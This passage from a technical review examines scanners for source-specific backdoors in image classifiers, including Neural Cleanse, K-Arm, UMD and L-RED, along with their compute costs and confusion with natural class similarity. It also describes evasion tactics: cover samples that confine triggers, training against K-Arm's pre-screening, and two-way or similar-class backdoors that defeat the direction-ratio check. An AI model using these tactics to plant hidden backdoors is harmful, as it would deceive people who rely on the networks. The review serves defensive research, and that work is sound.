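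Their explanation is that some classes resemble the source class, so a network that learns to respond to the trigger on automobiles will also respond to it on images with similar features. This can't be the whole explanation on traffic signs, where Tang and colleagues' box also worked on nearly all of the random images that belonged to no class. That network seems to have learned to respond to the box almost regardless of what else was in the picture, and the box failed on genuine signs only when their own features were strong enough to outweigh it.

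Collateral damage can also lead a pair scan to identify the wrong source class, because the smallest perturbation that moves a heavily damaged class to the target is about as small as the one for the true source. When the pair detector identified the wrong source in these tests, that class always had a damage rate above 88 per cent. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that a single-source backdoor with this much damage is hard to tell from one with several sources. The attacker's intent differs, but the trained networks may behave in almost the same way.

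Backdoors are source-specific to different degrees. A trigger intended for one source class can work on none, some or nearly all of the other classes.

### Why partial spillover did not save the per-label scan

The triggers in these 50 networks worked on more than one class, but Neural Cleanse still missed most of them when it measured size with the L1 norm, as in its original form.

For their main comparison, Xiang and colleagues required a pattern to flip 80 per cent of the images from all nine non-target classes. That is 7.2 classes' worth of images, and the source class supplies slightly less than one, so the attacker's trigger would have to flip an average of about 78 per cent of the images in the other eight. A trigger that flipped every image in four of those eight classes and none in the other four would flip only 55 per cent of the images across all nine. Under the original requirement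 of more than 99 per cent, one resistant class would rule the trigger out.

The search can still start from something like the attacker's trigger and enlarge it until the resistant classes flip too. If the trigger already works on most classes, it may need to grow only slightly, and the target's norm may stay low. If several classes resist strongly, the final pattern may be as large as those for clean labels. This would explain why Tang and colleagues saw the norm shrink steadily as the trigger worked on more images, well before the trigger alone could have met the requirement.

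### Both rates, measured together

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports attack success and collateral damage for the same attacks with and without cover samples. The cover samples were added to make the attack more "surgical". They came from every class that was neither source nor target, and there were as many of them as mislabelled images. The CIFAR-10 backdoors have one source class and the GTSRB backdoors have seven. Each figure is an average over ten networks.

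| Dataset and trigger | Attack success, no cover | Attack success, with cover | Non-source rate, no cover | Non-source rate, with cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small solid patch | 92.2% | 92.1% | 54.3% | 24.6% |
| CIFAR-10, faint chessboard | 90.5% | 94.0% | 58.4% | 24.4% |
| CIFAR-10, one altered pixel | 93.0% | 92.0% | 36.4% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-10, small faint patch | 90.5% | 91.7% | 41.8% | 6.5% |
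| GTSRB, small solid patch | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 6.5% |
| GTSRB, faint chessboard | 96.8% | 96.9% | 16.3% | 1.0% |
| GTSRB, one altered pixel | 97.0% | 96.4% | 85.8% | 4.1% |
| GTSRB, small faint patch | 93.8% | 95.8% | 10.9% | 1.6% |

In every row, cover samples lowered the rate at which the trigger worked on non-source images, while attack success changed by less than four percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the remaining rate seems to depend on how many cover samples the attacker used. The solid patch and the chessboard, which had only 50 and 100 cover samples, still worked on about a quarter of non-source images. The other two triggers had 1,000 or more cover samples.

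The solid-patch attack on GTSRB had seven source classes. Without cover samples, its trigger always worked on images from those classes, but it also worked on 98.8 per cent of images from the others, so the backdoor was effectively universal. Neural Cleanse identified the target in 90 per cent of these runs. If the 98.8 per cent figure were left out, that result would look like strong evidence that the scanner can find source-specific backdoors. With cover samples, the attack still succeeded 99.1 per cent of the time, but Neural Cleanse identified the target in only 44 per cent of runs.

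The other GTSRB triggers show that the non-source rate alone doesn't determine detection. For the single altered pixel, the rate fell from 85.8 to 4.1 per cent, but Neural Cleanse's score rose slightly, from 40 to 44 per cent. Its score on the faint patch hardly changed, from 60 to 58 per cent. On the chessboard, where there was much less spillover to remove, its score fell from 44 to 18 per cent. Differences of a few points mean little with ten networks per attack, and the scanner also raised false alarms in 38 per cent of runs on clean networks. But 44 per cent is far better than Tang and colleagues' results would suggest for a trigger that works on only about a fifth of the pooled images. Having seven source classes instead of one may have helped, as may the different network design.

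Some triggers rarely work outside their source classes, even without cover samples. The study also tested WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image, and Bpp, which reduces the number of colour levels. With one source class on CIFAR-10, WaNet worked on only 3.6 per cent of non-source images and Bpp on 2.5 per cent, and Neural Cleanse found neither. Low spillover alone does not explain this, because when every class except the target was a source, the scanner still missed every Bpp backdoor and found WaNet in only 26 per cent of runs. Neither trigger is a compact patch, which is what the scanner's mask was designed to recover.

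Spillover may not be the only reason Neural Cleanse did better against single-source chessboards in this study than in 2020. The later chessboard changed each affected pixel by more than twice as much, and the attacker poisoned about a tenth as many images. Xiang and colleagues reported the earlier damage rates as histograms, without the average needed for a direct comparison.

### The cost of confinement

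Confining a trigger more tightly to its source classes can make it less reliable. With the solid patch on CIFAR-10, the 2025 study kept the number of mislabelled images at 50 and varied the number of cover samples.

| Cover samples | Attack success | Non-source rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.2% | 54.3% |
| 25 | 93.6% | 29.3% |
| 50 | 92.1% | 24.6% |
| 100 | 87.1% | 12.5% |
| 150 | 88.9% | 11.8% |

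The first 25 cover samples nearly halved the trigger's success rate on non-source classes without lowering attack success on the source classes. Reducing the non-source rate to about 12 per cent lowered attack success by three to five points. Attack success fell further on a 40-class set of photographs from TinyImageNet with seven source classes. Cover samples lowered the non-source rate there from 83–91 per cent to 20–34 per cent, but attack success also fell, from 91–99 per cent to about 85 per cent. *CASSOCK* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) reports more generally that it has been difficult for source-specific attacks to combine high attack success with a low rate on other classes.

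An attacker who needs the trigger to work reliably may have to accept that it sometimes works outside its source classes, but this gives defenders limited help. Tang and colleagues kept the trigger's success rate high on source classes and low on others. Even on TinyImageNet, a trigger that works 85 per cent of the time is a serious threat.

### What evaluations report

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed how researchers evaluated backdoor defences in 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. Attack success was the most commonly reported measure, appearing in about 65 per cent of papers at AI conferences and 80 per cent at security conferences. The other measures they name are accuracy on clean inputs, certified accuracy, execution time and standard detection statistics such as precision and recall. None of these measures separates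 results for source classes from results for other classes. Some papers may still report how often a trigger works outside its source classes, because the review groups rarely used measures under "other".

The review defines attack success as the number of times the backdoor activates divided by the number of triggered inputs, but does not specify which classes those inputs come from. Depending on the classes used, the success rate for Tang and colleagues' most confined backdoor could be 98 per cent or about 7 per cent.

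Abad and colleagues define source-specific attacks in their background section, but they don't describe any of the five attacks in their experiments as source-specific. Their sensible guidelines ask for varied datasets and attacks, repeated runs, an attacker who knows the defence, and results on models without a backdoor. Researchers could follow all of them without finding out whether their defence works when the trigger works only on inputs from one class.

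Abad and colleagues also criticise the field's inconsistent terminology. For example, Tang and colleagues call the non-source trigger rate a "misclassification rate", Xiang and colleagues call it "collateral damage", and *CASSOCK* calls it a "false positive rate". The last term is especially confusing in detection research, where a false positive normally means a clean network that the detector flags.

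A detection rate for source-specific backdoors means little without the attack success rate on the source classes and the rate at which the trigger works on other classes. Reporting the number of source classes, the number of cover samples, and the detector's false-alarm rate on clean networks would also help readers compare studies.

Separate figures for each class would be better still, because very different backdoors can have the same average. The solid patch on CIFAR-10 worked on 54.3 per cent of images from eight non-source classes. It might have worked on nearly every image in four of them and few in the others, or on about half the images in each. In a pair scan that looks for patterns flipping 80 per cent of a class, the attacker's trigger would set an upper bound on the norms of five pairs in the first case, but only on that of the attacker's chosen pair in the second.

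## What a search over class pairs costs

A network with K labels has K(K − 1) source-target pairs, so a pair scan runs 90 searches for 10 labels, 1,806 for 43, and 999,000 for the 1,000 labels of the standard ImageNet task. A per-label scan runs 10, 43, and 1,000 searches.

Shen and colleagues built the K-Arm scanner largely because of this growth. They report that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning a 23-label network within 15 hours. On ten-label networks, however, Xiang and colleagues found that their pair detector ran somewhat faster than Neural Cleanse's ordinary per-label scan.

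### Why researchers disagree about the cost

Wang and colleagues say that testing pairs multiplies the computation Neural Cleanse needs by the number of labels, and Shen and colleagues agree. But Xiang and colleagues calculate that the pair scan and Neural Cleanse need the same number of back-propagations, the backward passes through the network that compute gradients. On networks with single-source, four-pixel backdoors, their pair detector took an average of 698 seconds and Neural Cleanse took 912.

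The two sides make different assumptions about how many images each step of a search uses. The work in a scan is roughly

work = number of searches × steps per search × images per step

Suppose that the defender has n clean images per class and that every search takes L steps. Xiang and colleagues assume that each step uses all the images available to the search. A per-label search has images from K − 1 classes and a pair search has images from one, so the totals are

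per-label scan: K × L × (K − 1)n

pair scan: K(K − 1) × L × n

With ten labels and 100 images per class, the per-label scan runs ten searches on 900 images each, and the pair scan runs 90 searches on 100 images each, so both process 9,000 images per pass.

If each step uses a fixed batch of B images, however many are available, the per-label scan takes K × L × B image evaluations and the pair scan takes K(K − 1) × L × B. The pair scan therefore needs K − 1 times as much computation, or 9 times as much for ten labels and 999 times as much for 1,000.

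Wang and colleagues' timings suggest that their searches used samples of this kind. They ran about ten iterations for each of a face-recognition network's 1,283 labels in 35 minutes, or 0.16 seconds per iteration. Their clean images came from a training set of 375,645 pictures. Using all of them in every iteration would have meant processing more than two million pictures a second, which is implausible for the single graphics card they used. Each side's estimate is therefore reasonable for its own kind of search.

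The timings on ten-label networks fit the equal-work formula fairly well. Each of the pair detector's 90 searches took about 7.8 seconds, and each of Neural Cleanse's ten took about 91 seconds. A Neural Cleanse search therefore took nearly twelve times as long, though it used only nine times as many images. Xiang and colleagues explain that moving all the other classes to the target usually takes more steps than moving one class, especially when the backdoor has a single source. The number of classes may not account for the whole difference, because Neural Cleanse also optimises both a mask and a pattern, while the pair detector optimises one perturbation.

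*L-RED* contains a better-controlled comparison, in which Xiang and colleagues ran the pair detector and their weighted per-label search on the same graphics card, with additive perturbations and eight images per class. The 90 pair searches took about 480 seconds and the ten weighted searches about 560, averaged over seven groups of CIFAR-10 networks. Cutting the weighted search to two images per class reduced its time to about 155 seconds, almost in proportion to the number of images.

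The equal-work formula gives both scans the same number of images per class, but the pair scan needs more. In *L-RED*, the pair detector was unreliable with only eight images per class. Suppose a reliable search needs M images in total. A pair search must take all of them from one class, while a per-label search can spread them over K − 1 classes. The work is then K × L × M for the per-label scan and K(K − 1) × L × M for the pair scan, so the pair scan again takes K − 1 times as much work.

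Searching every class pair takes much longer as the number of labels grows. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, the weighted search took less than three hours with one image per class, whereas Xiang and colleagues say the pair detector needs several days. On the 1,283-label face network, Wang and colleagues' per-label scan took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total. At 14.6 seconds per pair, scanning the network's 1,644,806 source-target pairs would take 278 days. The searches are independent, so a defender could run them on many graphics cards at once, but the total computation would stay the same.

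### Why halving the classes fails

Wang and colleagues suggested that a divide-and-conquer algorithm could reduce the extra factor from N, the number of labels, to log N, but they did not describe or test one. The obvious version is a binary search. For each target, the scanner would split the possible source classes in half, invert a trigger for each half, and repeat the process on the half with the smaller trigger. With 1,000 labels, this would take about ten rounds per target, or about 20,000 inversions in total instead of 999,000.

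Searching for one trigger across a group of classes saves searches, but it can miss a source-specific backdoor. As in the per-label scan, a single class that is hard to move to the target label is enough to keep the group's trigger large. The trigger is guaranteed to be small only if the attacker's trigger works on every class in the group. Pooled blood tests avoid this problem because one infected sample makes the whole pool test positive, so a negative result clears everyone in it.

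In an invented example, a target label has eight possible source classes. The attacker's trigger has a norm of 30 and works on one of them, while moving any of the other seven to the target takes a norm of at least 60. If a scanner splits the classes in half and looks for a trigger that moves every class in a half, it finds norms of at least 60 for both, because both contain clean classes. If it happens to keep the half with the source class and splits it again, the source class still shares its group with a clean class, so the norm is still at least 60. The small trigger appears only when the source class is tested alone, and by then the scanner has had to guess twice which group to keep.

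Testing half the classes together may still give a weak signal. A source class adds little to the difficulty of moving its half, so that half behaves roughly as if it had one class fewer. In a 1,000-label network, that means moving about 499 classes instead of about 500, a difference that ordinary variation between classes would probably hide. Even with only nine classes in the group, the unweighted search in *L-RED* missed most single-source backdoors. Spillover would strengthen the signal, but an attacker can reduce spillover with cover samples.

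The group search needs a success condition that a single class can satisfy, which the weights in *L-RED* provide. One search per target can then replace K − 1 pair searches without any halving, as long as the weights settle on the right class. At each step, the algorithm sets the weight of class s in proportion to

exp(q_s / τ), with τ = −log Q

where q_s is the share of class s that the perturbation flips and Q is the weighted share over all classes. When Q is small, τ is large and the weights are nearly equal. As Q approaches 1, τ approaches zero and the weights concentrate on the classes that flip most easily.

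A hand calculation suggests that a trigger affecting only its source class could defeat this rule. Suppose a ten-label network has one source class, and the current perturbation flips all of that class's images and none from the other eight non-target classes. The source class starts with a weight of 0.11. Applying the rule repeatedly raises this to about 0.18, where it stops. The weighted share is then also 0.18, far below the 0.9 the search requires, so the perturbation has to grow until it flips other classes too.

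Some spillover removes the obstacle. If the same perturbation also flips 90 per cent of two other classes and 30 per cent of the remaining six, the weights concentrate on the three vulnerable classes and the search soon reaches 0.9. Xiang and colleagues found that the classes with the most spillover received some of the weight. Their training sets had no cover samples, so spillover may partly explain the method's perfect score.

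### How K-Arm divides its time

A scanner can also save time by abandoning unpromising searches early. Wang and colleagues ran about ten iterations for each label in their 1,283-label network, then finished the search only for the 100 labels with the smallest triggers and 100 randomly chosen labels, which they used to estimate the normal spread. The scan took 1.3 hours instead of 5.2 and still found the backdoor, with an anomaly index of 3.92 compared with 3.91 for the full scan.

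Shen and colleagues found this shortcut much less reliable on networks from the TrojAI programme, because the true target's trigger can start large and shrink late in the search. They sampled 100 backdoored networks from each of four rounds of the programme. After two rounds of optimisation, the true target had the smallest trigger in only 60 to 70 per cent of the networks. With further optimisation, this rose to about 90 per cent. A scanner that permanently discards searches at the start would therefore miss many of the targets whose triggers shrink late.

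K-Arm postpones searches instead of discarding them. It is named after the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines, or arms, with unknown payouts. K-Arm treats each search as an arm. A network with K labels has K arms for universal backdoors and K(K − 1) for source-specific ones, for a total of K², or 529 for 23 labels.

K-Arm searches one arm at a time, in rounds. Each round ends when the search finds a smaller trigger that flips more than 99 per cent of the images, or after ten passes through the images. Every arm gets two warm-up rounds. After that, K-Arm picks the arm with the highest score 70 per cent of the time and a random arm 30 per cent of the time (an ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.3).

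The score combines how fast the trigger has shrunk with how small it is now:

score = (first size − current size) / time spent + 100,000 / current size

The first size is that of the first trigger that worked for the arm. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, but its explanation makes clear that faster shrinkage should raise the score.)

If an arm's trigger shrinks from 3,000 to 2,000 in five seconds, the arm scores 200 for shrinkage and 50 for size. If the trigger is down to 400 after 40 seconds, the arm scores 65 for shrinkage and 250 for size. The score therefore favours fast progress early in the scan and small triggers later.

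The random choices are meant to give neglected arms another chance, but with 529 arms, they would reach a given arm only about once in 1,760 rounds. In a large network, the scanner therefore depends mainly on the score and on starting with fewer arms.

K-Arm stops when it finds a small enough trigger or runs out of time. It compares the smallest trigger with a fixed limit, a norm of 300 for the TrojAI networks and 350 for ImageNet. Because the limit is fixed, K-Arm can leave most searches unfinished. Neural Cleanse's anomaly index and the pair detector's Gamma curve both depend on a good estimate of normal trigger sizes, and unfinished searches would make those sizes look too large. But a fixed limit suited to one set of images and networks may be wrong for another.

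### Ruling out pairs before the search

The warm-up alone takes a long time when there are many arms, so Shen and colleagues added a pre-screening step that relies on a side effect of poisoning. A poisoned picture contains the features of its source class as well as the trigger, and is labeled as the target class. The network may therefore learn a weak association between the source class and the target, and give the target a fairly high score even on clean source pictures.

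For each pair, the scanner runs the network on clean images of the source class and checks where the target ranks among all the labels. It keeps the pair if the target is in the top quarter for at least 90% of those images. For universal backdoors, it keeps a label that is in the top quarter for at least 65% of images from all classes.

The pair rule guarantees a large reduction. Only a quarter of the labels can be in the top quarter for any one picture, so at most 28 per cent of the labels can be in the top quarter for 90 per cent of a class's pictures. The reduction can be much larger in practice. Shen and colleagues cut 1,000 labels to 20 in their universal scans of ImageNet networks without losing accuracy.

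Pre-screening also takes little compute, because one forward pass on a picture gives the scores for every label. With 20 pictures per class, screening all 999,000 pairs of a 1,000-label network takes 20,000 forward passes and no gradient computations.

Cover samples should not remove this side effect from the source class, because they come from other classes. They might stop the target from ranking highly across all classes, but the pair rule tests each source class separately. Pre-screening can save time, but it will also tend to keep pairs of similar classes, since a clean network may well give "dog" a high score on pictures of cats.

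### Timings on the TrojAI networks

Each of the first four TrojAI rounds provided over 1,000 training networks, about half of them backdoored. Shen and colleagues compared scanners on 3,231 of these, leaving out networks whose trigger was a photographic filter because some rival scanners could not handle them. The table gives each scanner's accuracy in telling clean networks from backdoored ones and its average time per network. "Early discarding" is the shortcut of finishing only the searches that look best at the start.

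| Scanner | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72%, 624 s | over 30,000 s | over 30,000 s | over 30,000 s |
| Neural Cleanse, early discarding | 71%, 508 s | 51%, 3,708 s | 58%, 3,483 s | 55%, 3,210 s |
| K-Arm, scheduler only | 90%, 276 s | 76%, 1,957 s | 79%, 1,740 s | 82%, 1,624 s |
| K-Arm, with pre-screening | – | 75%, 141 s | 79%, 166 s | 80%, 111 s |
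| Full K-Arm | – | 89%, 341 s | 91%, 291 s | 89%, 204 s |

In round 1, where the networks had only five labels, the exhaustive scan took little more than twice as long as K-Arm. In the later rounds, the full K-Arm was at least 88 times as fast as Neural Cleanse. The scheduler made the scan at least 15 times faster, and pre-screening made it about 13 times faster again while lowering accuracy by no more than two percentage points. To rule out natural triggers, the full version also inverts a trigger in the opposite direction for promising pairs. This roughly doubles the time but raises accuracy by 9 to 14 points.

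Early discarding did little better than guessing in rounds 2 to 4, despite taking around an hour per network. It worked on Wang and colleagues' face network, but they tested only that one network, and its backdoor was universal.

K-Arm also did well on test networks that Shen and colleagues could not see. The programme ran submitted scanners on its own server and allowed an average of 600 seconds per network from round 2 onwards. K-Arm took 201 to 290 seconds per network across the four rounds and came first in two and second in two. This test included filter triggers. K-Arm would score a randomly chosen backdoored network higher than a randomly chosen clean one about 90 per cent of the time.

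These results combine universal and source-specific backdoors, so the accuracy of 89 to 91 per cent doesn't measure how often K-Arm finds a trigger that works on only one class. The paper also doesn't report how often the triggers worked outside their source classes. The timings are more informative because the scanner had to consider pairs whichever type of backdoor a network contained.

### A thousand labels

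Shen and colleagues also tested K-Arm on 13 ImageNet networks, six with source-specific backdoors and seven clean. They write that Neural Cleanse took two weeks per network and could not finish. The full K-Arm took about 4,000 seconds, a little over an hour, and classified all 13 correctly.

| Scanner | Accuracy | Time per network |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | – | over 1,000,000 s |
| Neural Cleanse, early discarding | 54% | 171,000 s |
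| ABS | 100% | 389,000 s |
| K-Arm, scheduler only | 85% | 86,000 s |
| K-Arm, with pre-screening | 85% | 2,000 s |
| Full K-Arm | 100% | 4,000 s |

A perfect score on so few networks leaves a lot of uncertainty. Six detections out of six are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 61 per cent, and no false alarms in seven clean networks with a false-alarm rate as high as 35 per cent. Early discarding scored 54 per cent, the same as a scanner that calls every network clean.

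The two-week figure is best read as a minimum. In the same study, Neural Cleanse took 221,000 seconds to scan ImageNet for universal backdoors, or 221 seconds per label. At that rate, 999,000 pairs would take about seven years. Two weeks would allow only 1.2 seconds per pair, so the scan had probably covered a small fraction of them by then.

The time for K-Arm's scheduler without pre-screening is also puzzling. Divided among a million arms, 86,000 seconds is less than a tenth of a second each, which seems too short for two warm-up rounds on a large network, so the scan may not have reached every arm. The time with pre-screening is more plausible, because few pairs may have passed the screening. The ImageNet test therefore supports the claim that a 1,000-label network can be scanned in about an hour, but it is weak evidence for an exact speed-up over an exhaustive search.

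### An attack on the pre-screening

Attackers can try to evade K-Arm's pre-screening, because K-Arm may never search a pair that the filter rejects. Shen and colleagues tested this by training ten CIFAR-10 networks to hide the side effect that the filter checks for, varying the strength of the attack.

| Strength of the attack | Accuracy on clean pictures | Detected by K-Arm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 100% |
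| Weak | 78.1% | 100% |
| Medium | 71.4% | 70% |
| Strong | 65.5% | 40% |

At a still higher strength, accuracy fell to 35.4 per cent and the backdoor stopped working. Evading the filter therefore meant a large loss of accuracy, and a buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might reject a network that fell 14 points short, though a buyer with an unusual task may not know. The networks were also less accurate to begin with than Xiang and colleagues' clean CIFAR-10 networks, which reached about 91 per cent, and a more skilful attacker might lose less accuracy.

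A defender who suspects such an attack can switch off the filter, though the scan then takes longer. Scanning without the filter took about half an hour per network in the later TrojAI rounds, but it is much less practical for a network with 1,000 labels. Shen and colleagues did not find a way to attack the scheduler or the trigger inversion and left that to future work.

### The cost of comparing triggers

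UMD, the detector that checks whether one class pair's trigger works on other pairs, inverts a trigger for every pair before comparing them. Xiang and colleagues report that this takes about 0.3 hours per network on CIFAR-10, 2.5 hours on the GTSRB traffic signs and 4.3 hours on Imagenette, on one graphics card. They consider this acceptable for a scan that a defender runs once, before using the network.

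| Dataset | Pairs | Picture size (pixels) | Time per network | Time per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 32 × 32 | 0.3 hours | 12 s |
| GTSRB | 1,806 | 32 × 32 | 2.5 hours | 5 s |
| Imagenette | 90 | 224 × 224 | 4.3 hours | 172 s |

Image size can affect scan time as much as the number of classes does. Imagenette has the same number of class pairs as CIFAR-10, and the researchers used the same network design for both. But Imagenette's images have 49 times as many pixels, and its scan took 14 times as long. GTSRB has 20 times as many pairs as CIFAR-10, but its scan took only about eight times as long. This may be partly because UMD repeated each patch search three times on GTSRB and five times on the other two datasets.

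The comparisons add little to these times. UMD has to put each inverted trigger on the clean pictures of every class and see which labels the network gives them. One pass over a class's pictures is enough for all the pairs with that source class, because it shows how many pictures went to each possible target. With n pictures per class, the number of extra forward passes is

K(K − 1) × K × n

With ten pictures per class, this takes 9,000 passes for ten labels and about 777,000 for 43. For patch triggers, UMD uses 20 pictures per class and needs a second set of comparisons, which takes twice as many passes.

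If each search takes 300 steps and each step takes as much compute as three forward passes per picture, inversion takes the equivalent of 900 passes per picture, and the comparisons take K. The comparisons would add about 1 per cent to the work for ten labels and 5 per cent for 43. For 1,000 labels, they would more than double it, and UMD would also have to handle nearly a trillion transferability values, though most would be zero.

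Xiang and colleagues suggest speeding up the inversion with K-Arm's warm-up or the weighted search from *L-RED*. Both would need changes to work with UMD, which evaluates a group of pairs by comparing its trigger sizes with those of all the other pairs. K-Arm leaves most searches unfinished, and the weighted search finds only one trigger per target, so neither provides all the trigger sizes for that comparison.

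In the final report of the TrojAI programme, published in 2026, Reese and colleagues describe trigger inversion as more powerful than analysing a network's weights, but computationally intensive. They found weight analysis faster but much less effective on large, complex networks. They consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for large language models, partly because there are so many possible inputs.

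DFBScanner and HTell finish in milliseconds because they do not search over class pairs, but neither has been clearly tested on source-specific backdoors, so their speed is not yet evidence that defenders can skip the search.

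## Telling an inserted trigger from natural class similarity

A small trigger is evidence of tampering only if clean networks rarely have one, and they often have one between two similar classes. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a clean ImageNet network. A patch of 25 by 25 pixels in the corner of hummingbird pictures made the network classify 78 per cent of them as juncos, another small bird. When enlarged, the patch shows features of a junco's eyes and beak. A natural trigger like this works like an attacker's trigger, but it comes from what the network correctly learned about the two classes.

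Natural triggers were common in the TrojAI competition, where the images showed synthetic traffic signs, some of which differed only in a small central symbol. Shen and colleagues describe a clean network from round 4 in which classes 4 and 20 look alike. Their scanner, K-Arm, found a small pattern resembling the symbol of class 20 that made the network classify images of class 4 as class 20, and a pattern of similar size that did the reverse. Neural Cleanse and ABS both reported this network as backdoored. In round 2, Liu and colleagues found that up to 40 per cent of the 552 clean networks had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from inserted ones.

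### Why pairs suffer more than labels

*Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), a later version of this work, gives the trigger size for all 90 class pairs of a clean CIFAR-10 network. Turning cats into dogs took a trigger of size 24, the smallest of the 90, while turning automobiles into dogs took one of size 78. A pattern that turns every class into dogs must also work on automobiles, so its size can't be below 78 unless the search missed a smaller trigger.

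The same reasoning gives each of the ten labels a minimum size between 68 and 92, while the pair sizes run from 24 to 92. A pair scan reveals the similarity of cats and dogs, which a per-label scan misses because the classes that are harder to move determine each label's minimum size.

The number of pairs makes this worse. If trigger sizes in a clean network followed a normal distribution and a scanner flagged anything more than two standard deviations below the mean, each search would have a 2.3 per cent chance of a false flag. The last column of the table also assumes independent searches.

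| Scan | Searches | Expected false flags | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 labels | 10 | 0.2 | 21% |
| All pairs of 10 labels | 90 | 2 | 87% |
| 43 labels | 43 | 1 | 63% |
| All pairs of 43 labels | 1,806 | 41 | almost 100% |

A stricter cutoff can correct for the number of searches. To keep the chance of any false flag at 5 per cent, a scan of 1,806 pairs would need a cutoff of about four standard deviations. The pair detector's p-value makes a similar adjustment automatically. But these adjustments only guard against false flags that arise by chance. The cat-to-dog trigger is small because cats look like dogs, so it would still be an outlier if the scanner searched again from other random starting points.

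In a backdoored CIFAR-10 network from the same study as the clean one, the attacker's trigger turned automobiles into airplanes, and the smallest trigger for that pair had a size of 21. Applying Neural Cleanse's anomaly index to the 90 pair sizes of each network gives 1.9 for the clean network's cat-to-dog pair and 1.8 for the backdoored pair. The clean network looks slightly more suspicious even though its smallest trigger is larger, because its typical pair sizes are larger too. These are only two networks, but the average sizes across five clean and five backdoored networks were also close, at 25.8 for natural triggers and 19 for inserted ones.

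A scanner can raise more false alarms if it accepts larger triggers or searches more thoroughly. The patch triggers in TrojAI's round 2 covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a scanner has to accept large patterns to catch them all. When Liu and colleagues let ABS accept patterns of up to 3,200 pixels, it wrongly flagged over 400 of the 552 clean networks. Shen and colleagues attribute some of Neural Cleanse's errors to its exhaustive optimisation, which keeps shrinking the patterns for clean labels until many are as small as a backdoor's.

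### Whether a natural trigger is a false alarm

A natural trigger is a real weakness, because anyone who finds it can use it to fool the network. Xiang and colleagues suggest running their pair search on clean networks to find fragile class pairs and improve the training. But inserted and natural triggers call for different responses. A buyer should reject a network that somebody has tampered with. Replacing a clean network is less useful, because the new one would probably confuse the same two birds.

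Inserted triggers and natural class similarity also respond differently to repair. Liu and colleagues retrained their ten networks on correctly labelled pictures carrying the inverted triggers, with the same budget for each. The average size of the smallest trigger rose from 19 to 97 in the backdoored networks but only from 25.8 to 60.2 in the clean ones. The clean networks also lost more accuracy, 2.8 percentage points compared with 1.0. Natural triggers are harder to remove because the network must separate two classes that really are alike, whereas an inserted trigger depends on an association that normal pictures never use.

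### Correcting for confusion

Xiang and colleagues designed a correction for class pairs that a network already confuses. If the network classifies 10 per cent of clean cat images as dogs, a search for a perturbation that makes it classify 80 per cent of them as dogs starts with some already misclassified, so the perturbation it finds will be misleadingly small.

The correction estimates how much perturbation this head start is equivalent to. During the search, the detector records the size of the perturbation and the share of pictures flipped. It fits a curve, normally a cubic, to these points and extends it back to where the share would be zero, then adds the extra distance to the pair's size. In an invented example, the model classifies 10 per cent of cats as dogs with no perturbation, and every 0.1 of perturbation adds another 10 per cent. The search reaches 80 per cent at a size of 0.7.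 Extending the line back to zero adds 0.1, for a corrected size of 0.8.

In the CIFAR-10 test, the corrected detector caught 24 of the 25 networks with four-pixel triggers, while the uncorrected one caught 23. The other results were the same. The test could not show whether the correction prevents false alarms, because the uncorrected detector had raised none on the clean networks.

The correction assumes that a network will sometimes mistake similar classes for each other. *EX-RAY* contains a counterexample, a clean TrojAI network with two classes of blue octagons that differ only in the symbol at the centre. A network can classify every image of these octagons correctly and still change its answer when a small patch replaces the symbol. The confusion between the two classes is then zero, so the correction is zero too. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that two classes can be very similar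 with little confusion between them, and that such a pair may need as small a perturbation as a backdoored one.

A small set of clean pictures also makes confusion between classes hard to measure. If a network mistakes 5 per cent of one class for another, a sample of ten pictures from the first class will contain no such mistake about 60 per cent of the time. The detector would then make no correction even though the pair of classes needed one.

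### Comparing the two directions

K-Arm's remedy relies on resemblance being mutual. If a small pattern makes the model classify class 4 signs as class 20 because the signs look alike, a small pattern should also do the reverse. A backdoor normally works in only one direction, so the trigger for the opposite direction should be much larger.

When K-Arm considers a pair, it therefore also optimises a trigger in the opposite direction and divides the first direction's score by the second's. Late in the search, when the scores depend mostly on trigger size, the ratio is roughly

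size of the trigger from t to s / size of the trigger from s to t

A high ratio means the pair is lopsided and so more likely to involve a backdoor. In the clean CIFAR-10 network, turning dogs into cats took a trigger of size 33, so the ratio for cat to dog is 33/24, or 1.4. In the backdoored network, turning airplanes into automobiles took a trigger of size 48, so the ratio is 48/21, or 2.3. The smallest triggers in the two networks were almost the same size, but the ratio distinguishes the networks.

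The check raised K-Arm's accuracy in rounds 2 to 4 of the competition from 75–80 per cent to 89–91 per cent. Shen and colleagues apply it only to source-specific searches, because they found that natural features rarely cause this confusion in searches for universal backdoors. They report accuracy over clean and backdoored networks together, so readers can't tell how many false alarms the check prevented or how many real backdoors it made K-Arm miss.

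An attacker can undermine the premise by choosing a source and target that already look alike. Suppose a backdoor reduced the cat-to-dog trigger from 24 to 19, the average for inserted triggers, and left the dog-to-cat trigger at 33. The ratio would be 1.7, which would not stand out because deer and ship already have a ratio of 1.8 in the clean network. Attackers may also have a practical reason to choose similar classes. For instance, an attacker who wants a car to misread a speed limit needs it to mistake one speed-limit sign for another.

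An attacker could also plant a backdoor in both directions, so that the trigger turns A into B and B into A. Both triggers would be small, and the ratio of their sizes would be close to 1, as for a natural pair. The attacker would have to poison a second class but would not need to control training. The attack that Shen and colleagues designed against K-Arm targeted its pre-screening, so it provides no evidence about either weakness. The check filters out accidental similarity well, but an attacker who knows about it can evade it with little extra effort.

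### Comparing features instead of sizes

Symmetric feature differencing, the method in Liu and colleagues' 2022 paper, identifies the features a trigger relies on. A pattern that makes a model classify cats as dogs is natural if it works by adding the features that normally distinguish dogs from cats. If it works through other features, somebody probably inserted it.

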